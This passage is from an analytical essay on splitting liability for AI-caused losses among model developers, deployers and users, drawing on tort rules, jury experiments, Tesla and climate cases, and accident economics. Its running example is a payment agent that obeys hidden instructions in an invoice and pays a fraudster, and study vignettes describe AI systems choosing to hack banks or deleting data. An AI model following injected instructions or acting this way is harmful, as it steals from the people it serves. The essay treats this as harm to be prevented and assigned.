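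Dehez and Ferey also call a division of damages acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. In the usual form of this condition, a group can object if it has to pay more than its members could have prevented by behaving properly together. Any division is acceptable in version A, because each party could have prevented the entire loss. In version B, neither the deployer nor the user could have prevented any of the loss alone, so each can object to paying anything. The only acceptable division therefore makes the developer pay everything, as the but-for test does. Dehez and Ferey show that weighted Shapley shares are acceptable in the cases they study, but this result does not extend to version B. To make the deployer and the user pay in version B, a court must reject their objection that neither could have prevented any of the loss alone.

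### What a calculation needs as evidence

All these measures require evidence about what would have happened without each lapse. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose that AI agents should produce such evidence as they run. "Provenance" here means a record that connects each step to the component behind it, and each component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it. Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution as

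κ = Pr(harm given what happened) − Pr(harm if we remove the party's relevant decisions)

A party bears responsibility in proportion to κ, but only if a reasonably informed actor in its position should have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or certification.

In the payment-agent case, investigators would need the invoice with its invisible text, the exact version of the model, a log of the agent's actions, and a copy of the approval request as the user saw it. They could then run the invoice many times through both the original model and a more resistant one, since language models can respond differently each time. If the original model prepared the fraudulent payment in 80 of 100 runs and the resistant one in 5, the developer's contribution in version A would be about 0.75. They could test a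 payee check in the same way. But the deployer's share in version B depends on whether this user would have noticed a flag, which no rerun could establish. Different firms would hold different parts of the record, so the client would also need a legal right to obtain it.

Better records would not solve the problem in version B. Because κ is the but-for test expressed in probabilities, it is zero there for both the deployer and the user. Hu and colleagues include a rule against evasion, but it only stops parties whose κ is above zero from escaping responsibility. Their framework would work better here if it replaced κ with the Shapley value.

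Hu and colleagues' "responsibility tensor" is a table with three dimensions: the party, the harm, and the kind of responsibility, such as law, professional standards or everyday practice. Each entry lies between 0 and 1, and a weighted average gives the party's overall share. Suppose the deployer scores 0.6 for practice and 0.2 for law. Its share is 0.4 if the two count equally and 0.3 if law counts three times as much. They leave these weights to the people who govern each field, and argue that writing them down exposes hidden disagreements. That is a good reason to record the weights, but choosing them makes the overall share partly a policy decision. The institutional share is also unsettled, because it is defined as whatever the other parties do not bear.

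Hu and colleagues also trained monitors to predict from a partial log whether an agent would fail, and tested them on four sets of tasks. The monitors did much better than chance. On web tasks, one monitor associated a badly chosen search query, typically made about a quarter of the way through a run, with a failure risk of 0.51. Hu and colleagues attribute that warning to the developer of the agent's search skill, for not specifying what it should retrieve.

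This is useful evidence that a system could stop some failures early, but predicting a failure doesn't identify its cause. The highest risk, 0.86, was for runs in which the agent went back to the home page early. An agent may go back because it is already lost, in which case preventing this would not help. To measure the developer's contribution, the researchers would have to change the search skill and count how many fewer runs failed.

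### How people assign causes to AI, users and developers

Courts often rely on common sense about causes, and where juries set percentages of fault, ordinary people judge how much each party contributed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read about a person and an AI system whose interaction led one of them to hack into bank accounts. Participants then rated each party's causal role and blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

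In the first experiment, with 50 people, a user asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided to hack a bank. Participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who made the decision. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, the user's rating was 82 and the AI's 62. When the AI chose the method, its rating was 80 and the user's 51. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

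Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles in a study with 160 participants. When the AI made the vague request and a person decided to hack the bank, participants gave the person a causal rating of 93 and the AI 27. They therefore judged a human more harshly than an AI for making the same choice.

The fourth experiment added a developer. In the version given to 81 participants, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the system after discovering that it could suggest attacks on banks. In another version, given to 78 participants, the user asked only for money, and the developer had not run adequate security tests.

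| Causal rating | User ordered the hacking | AI chose the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| User | 86 | 38 |
| AI system | 54 | 73 |
| Developer | 78 | 82 |

Participants gave the developer nearly the same causal rating whether it had known of the danger or had failed to look for it. Its blame ratings were also close, at 78 and 82. This suggests that a developer would gain little sympathy by not testing its model. The causal ratings didn't follow the but-for test either. When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the loss was more likely to have happened without the user than without the developer, yet they rated the user at least as much a cause as the developer.

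Carro and Lagnado conclude that introducing the developer lowered the ratings of the user but not of the AI. When the AI chose the method, the user's causal rating was 51 without a developer in the story and 38 with one. The evidence for this effect is weak because the two ratings come from separate experiments, and of the two stories, only the one without a developer said that the user wanted the money for a political campaign. In the first experiment, which mentioned neither a campaign nor a developer, the user's rating was only 42.

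A larger shift occurred in the fifth experiment, which had 80 participants in each version and described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out the model's instructions. When the AI chose the method, the user's causal rating was only 25, although the user had made the same request. This story also left out the campaign, but the rating was well below even the 42 in the first experiment. A defendant's lawyer might therefore make the client seem less responsible by describing the rest of the system in more detail.

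In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors and divide fault into percentages that add up to 100. Each juror judged two of four cases, which included a scam with a cloned voice and an AI agent that deleted a company's data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself, then did so again after learning that an AI cannot legally bear fault.

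About 36% of the jurors initially assigned some fault to the AI, which produced 97 divisions of fault to compare. In 71 of these, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in the second round instead of going entirely to the deployer. Much of this was rescaling, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 cases. One juror had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the same juror raised the victim's share to 25% and lowered the deployer's to 30%. If a court reduced damages of $1 million by the victim's share, that change would cost the victim $150,000.

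The jurors were better at ranking parties than at measuring their shares. Nguyen and colleagues had asked them whether each party helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. When a juror's answers implied that one party was more at fault than another, the juror assigned the first party at least as much fault as the second in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the percentages at random. When a juror gave the same answers for two parties, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, compared with 27% at random.

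## Legal rules for splitting damages

After a jury assigns percentages of fault, the court still needs a rule for who bears the share of a liable party that is bankrupt, settled early or never came to court. American states differ on that rule. The differences matter for AI because, as Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), there is little regulation of the most advanced models so far, so the ordinary law of torts, or civil wrongs, largely governs them.

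### One verdict under different rules

Suppose the client in the payment-agent case sues all three parties and the court holds them all liable. The jury puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the deployer and 20% on the user. If all three could pay, the developer would normally end up paying $500,000, the deployer $300,000 and the user $200,000. But the deployer is bankrupt, and nobody can collect its $300,000.

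Under several liability, each party owes the client only its own share. The client collects $500,000 from the developer and $200,000 from the user, and never recovers the remaining $300,000.

Under joint and several liability, each party owes the client the whole $1 million, although the client can collect it only once. The client would probably pursue the developer, which is likely to have the most money. The developer would pay $1 million, then bring a claim for contribution and recover $200,000 from the user and nothing from the deployer. It would therefore bear $800,000 of the loss with 50% of the fault. The client could instead collect everything from the user, who would then recover $500,000 from the developer and bear the other $500,000 with 20% of the fault.

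Courts can divide the missing share among the parties that can pay, in proportion to their fault, so that it doesn't matter whom the client sues. The developer, with 50% of the fault, takes on five sevenths of the missing $300,000, and the user, with 20%, takes on two sevenths. The developer then pays about $714,000 in total and the user about $286,000.

The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements of American law, set out these three rules and two hybrids in 1999. One hybrid makes a party liable for the whole sum only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold. The other makes every party liable for all of the victim's economic losses but only for its own share of other harm, such as pain. The client lost only money, so the second hybrid would work like joint and several liability.

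| Rule | Client receives | Developer pays | User pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $700,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several, client collects from developer | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several, client collects from user | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share spread by fault | $1,000,000 | $714,000 | $286,000 |
| Threshold of 50% or more | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
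| Threshold of more than 50% | $700,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |

The last two rows differ only because the developer's share is exactly 50%. The *2007 Minnesota Statutes* set the threshold at more than 50%, so one more percentage point of fault could have cost a developer there $300,000. Mock trials by Nguyen and colleagues suggested that jurors' percentages are too imprecise for a single point to matter that much.

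*Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States*, by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer (2018, updated June 2026), lists seven states with pure joint and several liability, 14 with pure several liability and 29 with some mixture. *Apportionment in Private Law* describes a similar shift towards several liability in some other common-law countries.

Contribution rules vary too. Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* presents a model law, adopted at least in part by many states, that splits the cost equally among the liable parties regardless of fault. If all three parties could pay, each would owe a third, which is also the Shapley result in version A. Alabama generally allows no contribution between wrongdoers, so if the client pursued only the user there, the user could end up paying the whole $1 million.

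An early settlement can also leave a gap between what a party pays and its share of the damages. Suppose the user settles with the client for $50,000, a quarter of its $200,000 share. Brewer (1985) compares two ways of adjusting the rest of the claim in *Where Is the Principle of Fairness in Joint and Several Liability*. Missouri's statute subtracted what the settling party had paid, so the developer would face a claim for $950,000. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, another model law, subtracts the settling party's whole share, so the developer would face a claim for $800,000 and the client would lose $150,000 by settling for less.

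### Who should bear the missing share

The argument for joint and several liability is that it protects innocent victims. Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable* explains that, under the law, it is less fair to leave an innocent victim unpaid than to burden a slightly responsible defendant who can afford to pay. The defendants therefore bear the risk that one of them is insolvent. Courts traditionally applied the rule where several people's acts had produced a single indivisible injury, which also supports applying it in version A, where each party's lapse caused the entire loss.

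Supporters of several liability reply that a company should answer for its own fault and not guarantee the debts of others, so the victim bears the risk of insolvency. Vandall's *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* traces the push for reform to a 1987 Florida case. A woman was hurt on a racing-car ride at Disney World when her fiancé's car bumped into hers. The jury put 14% of the fault on her, 85% on him and 1% on Disney. The couple later married, and because the law did not let her collect from her husband, Disney had to pay 86% of the damages, about $75,000.

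Vandall thinks the reformers overreacted to a rare set of facts, and adds that a carefully designed ride would have prevented the injury. A jury can find a company 1% at fault because someone else behaved far worse, even if the company could have prevented all of the harm. Critics who call Disney's bill absurd need to explain why the injured woman should have borne her fiancé's 85% share instead.

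A second argument for several liability concerns component suppliers, who are in a similar position to model developers. According to testimony to the Pennsylvania General Assembly in 2011, joint liability had caused a shortage of medical implants such as pacemakers and heart valves. Companies had stopped supplying the raw materials because lawsuits cost them more than they could earn from the sales, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to protect them. But according to the same testimony, courts were not finding these suppliers liable. The suppliers were losing money on legal fees, which a rule for dividing damages reduces only if it makes victims less likely to sue.

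The choice is harder when the victim was careless too. Suppose the stolen $1 million belonged to the accounting firm itself, which approved the payment without reading it. If the firm was 20% at fault, comparative fault reduces its claim to $800,000. With the deployer bankrupt, the firm would collect all $800,000 from the developer under joint and several liability, but only $500,000 under several liability. If the court divided the deployer's share between the developer and the firm in proportion to their fault, the firm would collect about $714,000 and absorb about $86,000 of that share.

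Under an older rule, contributory negligence, the firm would recover nothing, because any fault by the victim bars the claim. Vandall found in 2000 that Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still followed this rule. All four are also among the seven states with pure joint and several liability, so a victim there can recover full damages from any one liable defendant, but only if the victim was not at fault at all.

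Brewer argues that a court that has already compared everyone's fault should use the same comparison to divide a missing share. The California Supreme Court kept joint and several liability in 1978, partly because it thought a careless victim's conduct less wrongful than a careless defendant's. That reasoning justifies giving the victim a low percentage, but it doesn't explain why that percentage should have no effect on the missing share. Dividing the missing share by fault also protects an innocent client, because a party with no fault takes on none of it. The main drawback is that solvent defendants still pay for someone else's fault. Brewer found in 1985 that only Minnesota had adopted this approach as part of its comparative fault system.

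### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection into a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

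McGee settled with the victims, who then went to trial against Tesla. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), they argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Tesla blamed the driver alone. In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

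The jury set the victims' losses at $129 million, about $59 million for Benavides's estate and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share is $42.57 million, and $200 million in punitive damages brings its total to $242.57 million. Insurance Journal (2026) gives the compensatory awards as $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, but these are only Tesla's shares.

McGee's 67% comes to $86.43 million, far more than most drivers could pay. Florida uses several liability, so Tesla does not owe any of it. The state's statute (as published by FindLaw) also lets a jury assign fault to a non-defendant if a defendant pleads and proves that person's fault. Hawkins Parnell & Young's *How Settlement Credits Work* (2019) explains that Florida courts do not deduct one party's settlement from another's damages in most tort cases, because each party owes only its own share. Tesla would therefore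 owe the same $42.57 million whether McGee had settled for a few thousand dollars or for his full share. Under pure joint and several liability, Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million, less a credit for the settlement.

If McGee had been the injured party, he would have recovered nothing under the same split of fault. Florida bars claims by anyone more than 50% at fault for their own harm, and Marquette Law School notes that most states would also have denied him damages. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, so the verdict is a poor guide to what Tesla would owe in those cases.

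In the payment-agent case, several liability would leave the client to bear whatever share of fault a jury assigned to the missing fraudster. Florida's statute makes an exception for actions based on an intentional tort. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the state's supreme court relied on that exception to stop the businesses responsible for a car park from reducing their liability by blaming a gunman who had shot a customer there. The legislature reversed the result for property owners in 2023, so Florida now treats a criminal's share of fault differently depending on whom the victim sues.

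Tesla's share of fault may also affect the punitive damages it owes. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. The trial court applied that multiple to the full $129 million, for a limit of $387 million. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, applies it only to Tesla's $42.57 million share. That would lower the limit to $127.7 million and cut the punitive award by at least $72 million. The Chamber warns that otherwise a company 1% at fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

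The Chamber relies on a 2023 case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a tobacco company's punitive damages with its reduced share of the loss. But the trial court's approach has some merit in principle, because McGee's search for his phone did not make Tesla's design decisions any better or worse.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems died in committee in March, Electrek reported.

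### When nobody knows whose product did the harm

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had fired carelessly towards a companion, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the full damages.

That solution works less well with many possible culprits. The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Two women alleged that they had developed cancer because their mothers took it, but they could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In the hunters' case, the one responsible was certainly in court, but so many companies had made DES that the one that made these pills might not be a defendant.

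The court made each company liable according to its share of the market, unless it could prove it had not made the pills in question. According to PastPaperHero's study guide *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, the rule applies only if the product is chemically interchangeable, the victim cannot identify the maker despite reasonable effort, and the defendants together represent a substantial share of the market. The same court held in 1985 that a company with 10% of national sales did not have a substantial share alone. In 1988 it confirmed that liability is several, meaning each company owes only its own share. If companies with 80% of the market are in court, a victim who lost $1 million therefore collects $800,000.

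Market-share liability makes most sense over many cases. Suppose 100 women each suffer a $1 million loss, and one company sold 40% of the pills. It probably harmed about 40 of them, causing about $40 million in losses. Under the rule, it pays each of the 100 women $400,000, which is also $40 million in total. But in any one case, it may be paying someone it never harmed. Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, objected that victims could now collect substantial damages without proof that any defendant had caused their injuries.

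### Emissions shares in climate law

Climate change differs from the DES cases because every large emitter contributed to the harm. An emitter's share of emissions measures its part in the actual cause, while a drug company's share of the DES market represents the chance that it made the pills. American courts have long been willing to count actual contributions. Brewer cites a 1920 Missouri case in which dog owners each paid in proportion to how many of the dogs that did the damage were theirs.

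Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, asked a German court to apply similar reasoning to the energy company RWE. His house stands below a glacial lake that has grown as the ice melts. The researcher Richard Heede had traced historical industrial emissions to fossil fuel and cement producers, and attributed 0.47% of the world total to RWE. Lliuya therefore asked RWE for 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, or about €17,000.

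The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed *Lliuya v. RWE* in May 2025 and allowed no further appeal. It put the chance that a flood would reach Lliuya's house within 30 years at about 1%, too low for the claim to succeed. But it also reasoned that German property law could, in principle, make a large emitter pay for protection in proportion to its emissions, and it rejected the defence that one company's emissions are too small a part of the total to matter. Because Lliuya lost, this reasoning does not bind other courts.

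The claim also shows how little a plaintiff can recover under several liability when a harm has so many contributors. Heede traced 63% of historical industrial emissions to 90 producers. If Lliuya had sued all 90 and won every case, he would still have had to find 37% of the money elsewhere.

Vermont and New York set companies' shares by statute instead of leaving the calculation to courts. Their 2024 climate superfund laws charge large fossil fuel companies for part of what climate change costs the state, without requiring proof of fault. Each company's charge depends on the emissions from fuel it extracted or refined, which is close to extraction-based accounting. The laws apply only to companies whose fuel produced more than a billion tonnes of emissions.

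New York set the total at $75 billion over 25 years and divides it among the companies above the threshold. A company with 5% of their combined emissions would owe $3.75 billion. Under Lliuya's approach, each company would instead pay a share of the total equal to its share of world emissions, and the state would bear the rest. New York thus makes the large emitters pay the small emitters' shares, much as a court can divide a bankrupt deployer's share between the developer and the user.

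Opponents challenged both laws in federal court before either state had collected any money. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute sued Vermont in December 2024, a group of 22 states sued New York in February 2025, and the federal government sued both states that May. They argued that federal law does not let a state charge companies for emissions around the world. Supporters of the laws responded that the charges pay for local damage and do not limit emissions.

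### Could shares of model use set liability?

A court could in theory treat language models like the drug DES and divide a loss among developers according to how much people use their models. It would have no reason to do so in the payment-agent case, because the deployer knows which model it bought and its logs should record which version read the invoice. With those records, the client can sue the right developer, and competitors don't have to pay for a flaw in someone else's model.

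Records are often missing when the harm comes from a stranger. For example, a victim who sends money after hearing a cloned voice may never learn which model produced it. These cases come closest to *Sindell*, because the victim, through no fault of their own, cannot identify the maker.

AI cases do not meet the court's other conditions as easily. DES pills followed the same formula, but language models differ in how often they fail. Suppose two developers each supply half the market for bookkeeping agents, and a court knows that one of their models caused a loss but can't tell which. One model obeys hidden instructions in 2% of attacks and the other in 6%. If attackers target both equally, the second model is three times as likely to have caused the loss. If the developers together owe $500,000, a court that divided it by market share would charge each $250,000. A court that multiplied market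 share by failure rate would charge the developer of the safer model $125,000 and the other $375,000.

The second method is fairer, but it depends on tests that cover the same attacks and the same versions of each model, and on the right measure of use. Summarizing news articles does not expose anyone to payment fraud, so the relevant figure in a fraud case would be how many invoices each model has processed with access to someone's money. A developer that runs its own model may be able to estimate this, but the developer of an open-weight model usually cannot, because people run copies on their own machines. If most of the models likely to have caused the harm were open-weight, the court might have neither reliable shares nor defendants who represent enough of the market.

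Even with perfect figures, shares of use would only divide a loss among rival developers. In the two-developer example, the jury still had to assign 50% to model developers as a group and the rest to the deployer and the user. Emissions shares avoid that step only because the climate laws have already chosen which part of the supply chain to charge. A legislature could likewise charge AI developers by use for losses that nobody can trace, but a unit of use would measure harm much less reliably than a tonne of carbon dioxide does.

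## How each division changes the care that parties take

Companies usually know before a loss happens how courts will divide it, so the rule also affects how much they spend on prevention. Economists who study accident law judge rules mainly by this effect, and look for the one that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. That rule may not be the one that divides a past loss most fairly.

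### Why no split makes both parties act

Suppose the payment agent has an 8% chance each year of losing a client's $1 million. The developer can halve that chance by spending $15,000 a year on training the model to resist hidden instructions. The deployer can also halve it by spending $12,000 a year on a payee check. If both act, the chance falls to 2%. We leave the user out for now and assume that each company minimises its average costs.

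| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Average yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Developer only | $15,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| Deployer only | $12,000 | $40,000 | $52,000 |
| Both | $27,000 | $20,000 | $47,000 |

The total is lowest when both act. Suppose both are strictly liable, meaning they pay for a loss however careful they were, and the law fixes their shares in advance. If the deployer already has its check, the developer's training reduces the average loss from $40,000 to $20,000. The developer saves only its own share of that $20,000 reduction, so it will spend $15,000 on training only if it bears at least 75% of the loss. By the same reasoning, the deployer will spend $12,000 on its check only if it bears at least 60%. These shares add up to 135%, so no split of 100% makes both act.

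If the developer bears more than 70% of the responsibility, only the developer acts, and if it bears less than 40%, only the deployer does. Between 40% and 70%, each would act if it expected the other not to, so each has a reason to wait for the other. With an even split, for example, the training saves the developer $20,000 a year if the deployer has no check, but only $10,000 if the deployer has one.

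A traditional solution is to make the "least-cost avoider" liable, the party that can reduce the harm most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this idea to the AI supply chain. In our example the least-cost avoider is the deployer, and making it bear the whole loss brings the total cost to $52,000 a year. No fixed split does better, but the total would be $5,000 lower with both precautions in place. The same work warns that where several parties could each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in reducing it.

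Adding parties further weakens each one's incentive to take care. In an example from Dillbary, any one of four bystanders could prevent an expected harm of $100 by spending $60. If they would share the liability equally, each expects to pay $25, so nobody spends the $60.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the same difficulty among people who work together and share what they produce. Each member's effort adds to the team's output but is a burden to that member. Nobody can observe anyone else's effort, so each member's pay can depend only on the team's output, and the payments must add up to that output. No rule for sharing the output then leads every member to make the efficient amount of effort. Border (2004) states and proves this theorem in lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*.

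The reason is that a member makes the efficient effort only if an extra dollar of output raises their pay by a full dollar, or sᵢ′(x) = 1. If this were true of all n members, each extra dollar of output would raise total pay by n dollars, but there is only one dollar to share. Border points out that this argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output, and he gives a longer proof for the rest. Because nobody knows who slacked, any fall in output must cost every member enough to deter them from slacking, and these penalties add up to more than the fall.

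The theorem assumes that people can vary their effort by small amounts. If precautions are all-or-nothing and cheap enough, some split may lead both parties to take them. Suppose the developer could protect 1,000 customers with one fix costing $1.5 million a year, or $1,500 per customer. It would make the fix if it bore at least 7.5% of each loss, and both parties would act if its share were between 7.5% and 40%. When care comes in degrees, such as hours of testing, a party that bears only part of the loss always takes too little. A developer that bears 40% of the losses will skip any testing that prevents less than $2.50 of loss for each dollar it costs.

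Better records could also help. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a rule that divides exactly what the team produces can generally work if people can observe enough separate outcomes. Two parties who each choose a single level of effort would need at least three such outcomes, but a court that sees only the $1 million loss has one.

### Rules that make both parties act

Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treat both precautions as part of reasonable care, a developer that skips the training while the deployer has its check in place is the only careless party and must pay for every loss, an average of $40,000 a year. It would rather spend $15,000 on the training. The deployer will spend $12,000 on its check for the same reason.

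The two would not both choose to be careless either. Their combined liability would average $80,000 a year, so carelessness would save the developer money only if its share were below 18.75%, and the deployer only if its share were below 15%. Their shares add up to 100%, so at least one of them will take care, and the other then has to take care as well. Neither then expects to pay damages, so the split hardly matters.

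Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, give a general version of this argument for two firms that dump waste at the same landfill under joint and several liability. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, had already found that several kinds of rule lead to efficient care when two parties injure a third and courts have complete information.

Several liability produces too little care in the landfill example because a careless firm pays only in proportion to the waste it dumped, and the victim bears the careful firm's share. This result depends on dividing the damage by waste. If a jury divides it by fault, the careful firm has no share and the careless one still owes everything. But the problem returns if the jury can assign fault to someone who will never pay. If it assigns 70% to the missing fraudster, a careless developer's average bill falls from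 $40,000 to $12,000, less than the cost of the training.

*Reforming Torts and Reducing Accidents* (Friedman 2018) describes a rule that bases each party's share on how careful each of them was, without requiring the court to decide whether either should have acted differently. In a simple version, a party that alone skips its precaution pays the whole loss, and otherwise the two split it equally. If both take their precautions, the developer pays $15,000 for training and an average of $10,000 in damages, compared with $40,000 if it alone skipped the training. The deployer likewise pays $22,000 instead of $40,000. Both therefore take their precautions, and the client always receives exactly $1 million. Holmstrom's theorem does not rule this out because the court can see what each party did.

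If the court cannot see the precautions, it can make each party pay the full loss. The developer and the deployer would each owe $1 million, so each would save the whole $20,000 a year by adding its precaution. This deliberately counts the loss twice, since together they pay $2 million for a $1 million loss. Holmstrom similarly has an outsider run a scheme in which the payments do not add up to the output. In a version by Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson, described by Kornhauser and Revesz, each injurer pays for the additional damage it causes, and the total again exceeds the victim's loss.

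The client should not receive the surplus, because it would then gain $1 million from every loss and have a reason to let losses happen. Even ordinary compensation can make a victim less careful. If the accounting firm lost its own money and could recover all of it, it would have little reason to read the approval requests. Friedman credits the economist Robert Cooter with naming this kind of conflict the "paradox of compensation".

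Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes that owners of driverless cars pay accident damages to the state. In his example, two driverless cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. If each owner is strictly liable to the other, each pays $25,000 and receives $25,000, so each bears only $25,000 of the $50,000 accident, the same as with no liability at all. If they pay the damages to the state instead, each bears the full $50,000 (their own loss plus the damages) and has the right incentive to demand a safe car and to limit how far it travels. Shavell expects victims to rely on their own insurance.

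In *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, Cooter and Porat (2005) propose making each party liable for all harm above a target, including harm that others caused, and for none below it. In their example, every factory is liable for all the pollution above a clean-air target, so the factories meet the target and pay nothing. Suppose 1,000 accounting firms use the same payment agent, and the target is the roughly 20 losses a year they would suffer if the developer provided the training and the deployer included the check. If the developer skipped the training, there would be about 40 losses, and it would owe $20 million for the extra 20. The training costs $15 million for all 1,000 firms, so the developer would provide it. The deployer would include the check, which costs $12 million, because it would also owe $20 million if it left the check out. A regulator could apply this rule without inspecting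 either company, although both would sometimes have to pay because losses exceeded the target by chance.

### When these rules fail

Negligence works only if courts know what reasonable care is. If a court believes that nobody can do much about hidden instructions, it will not require the training, and the total cost rises to $52,000 because only the deployer acts. A court can also require too much. If it required a $30,000 training programme that worked no better than the $15,000 one, the developer would still buy it to avoid liability for every remaining loss. Shavell doubts that courts could judge the many design decisions behind a driverless car. Strict liability avoids this problem because a company that bears the full loss has a reason to use every worthwhile precaution, including those that courts do not know about.

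Courts also have to decide what counts as a cause. According to *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, the but-for test can distort incentives under negligence when several parties contribute to a harm. In version B of the payment-agent case, the but-for test, unlike the NESS test, would excuse both the deployer and the user, so each could safely neglect its precaution as long as the other did too.

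No liability rule works well on a party that cannot pay the damages. Suppose the developer is careful and the deployer has $200,000 in assets. Skipping the payee check saves the deployer $12,000 but creates a 4% chance of losing the $200,000, which is an average loss of $8,000. The deployer would need at least $300,000 in assets before the threat of liability made the check worthwhile.

One party's lack of money can make another party careless too. Suppose two firms use a landfill, and one, which has no assets, dumps so much waste that the cleanup will cost $10 million even if the other dumps little. The other firm has $4 million. Under joint and several liability, it would lose all $4 million however much it dumped, so it has no reason to dump less. Under several liability, it might owe only $1 million if it dumped little, and could keep the other $3 million. Kornhauser and Revesz call this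 a "domino" effect and conclude that neither rule is always better. If the second firm is rich enough to pay for the whole cleanup, joint and several liability gives it the better incentive. A large AI developer whose customers are small deployers is closer to that position.

*Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Jacob and Lovat, 2016) would base each party's share on what the parties can pay. If the developer has $900,000 and the deployer $400,000, the developer must pay at least $600,000 of a $1 million loss and the deployer at least $100,000. Only the remaining $300,000 can be divided freely between them. The victim then receives the full amount, but neither party faces the whole loss, so the deployer still takes too little care.

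Even when both companies are careful, people may use the product too much. Suppose the agent saves an accounting firm $40,000 a year. Under negligence, the developer and the deployer spend $27,000 a year on precautions and owe nothing for the losses that still occur, so they can sell the agent for $30,000 and the firm will buy it. But the firm's clients lose an average of $20,000 a year. Precautions and losses together cost $47,000 a year, more than the agent saves. If the companies were liable for all losses regardless of care, they would have to charge at least $47,000, and the firm would not buy it.

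A careful driver who owes nothing for accidents has no reason to consider the risk that extra driving creates for others. Economists call this the problem of activity levels, and driving is their usual example. *Sharing Residual Liability* cites statistics suggesting that someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence takes better account of benefits to outsiders than strict liability does. If the payment agent also saved suppliers $10,000 a year by paying them sooner, its total benefit would be $50,000 and using it would be worthwhile. Strict liability would still push the price above what the accounting firm was willing to pay. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on whether AI products do more uncompensated good or more uncompensated harm, which is very hard to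 measure.

Making the developer and the deployer each pay the full loss gives them a reason to hide it. Hiding a $1 million loss would save them $2 million between them, so they could repay the client privately and still be $1 million better off. Shavell thinks his scheme suits driverless cars because electronic systems will record their accidents, but he is unsure whether to recommend it more widely. A payment agent also keeps records, but the deployer usually holds them.

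### The case for making developers liable

One argument for holding developers responsible is that they control the model. A developer can correct a flaw for everyone who uses the model, whereas a deployer can protect only its own customers. This makes the developer the least-cost avoider for flaws that one fix can remove. The argument is weaker for harms that depend on how a particular business uses the model, because preventing them may require a different safeguard for each customer.

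Another argument for strict liability is that courts would not have to decide how a developer should have trained its model. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for advanced AI. Some disasters could cost more than any company owns, so the threat of having to pay compensation would not deter developers enough from risking them. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases that arose from the same dangers, so that developers would pay something for those risks while they still could. This assumes that smaller accidents will come first and that courts can recognise which of them were warnings of a larger disaster.

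Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If a model behaves much as a criminal would, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without knowing how the developer trained the model or showing what the developer did wrong. An agent that sends a client's money to a thief might qualify. The jury would still have to decide whether the developer was careless.

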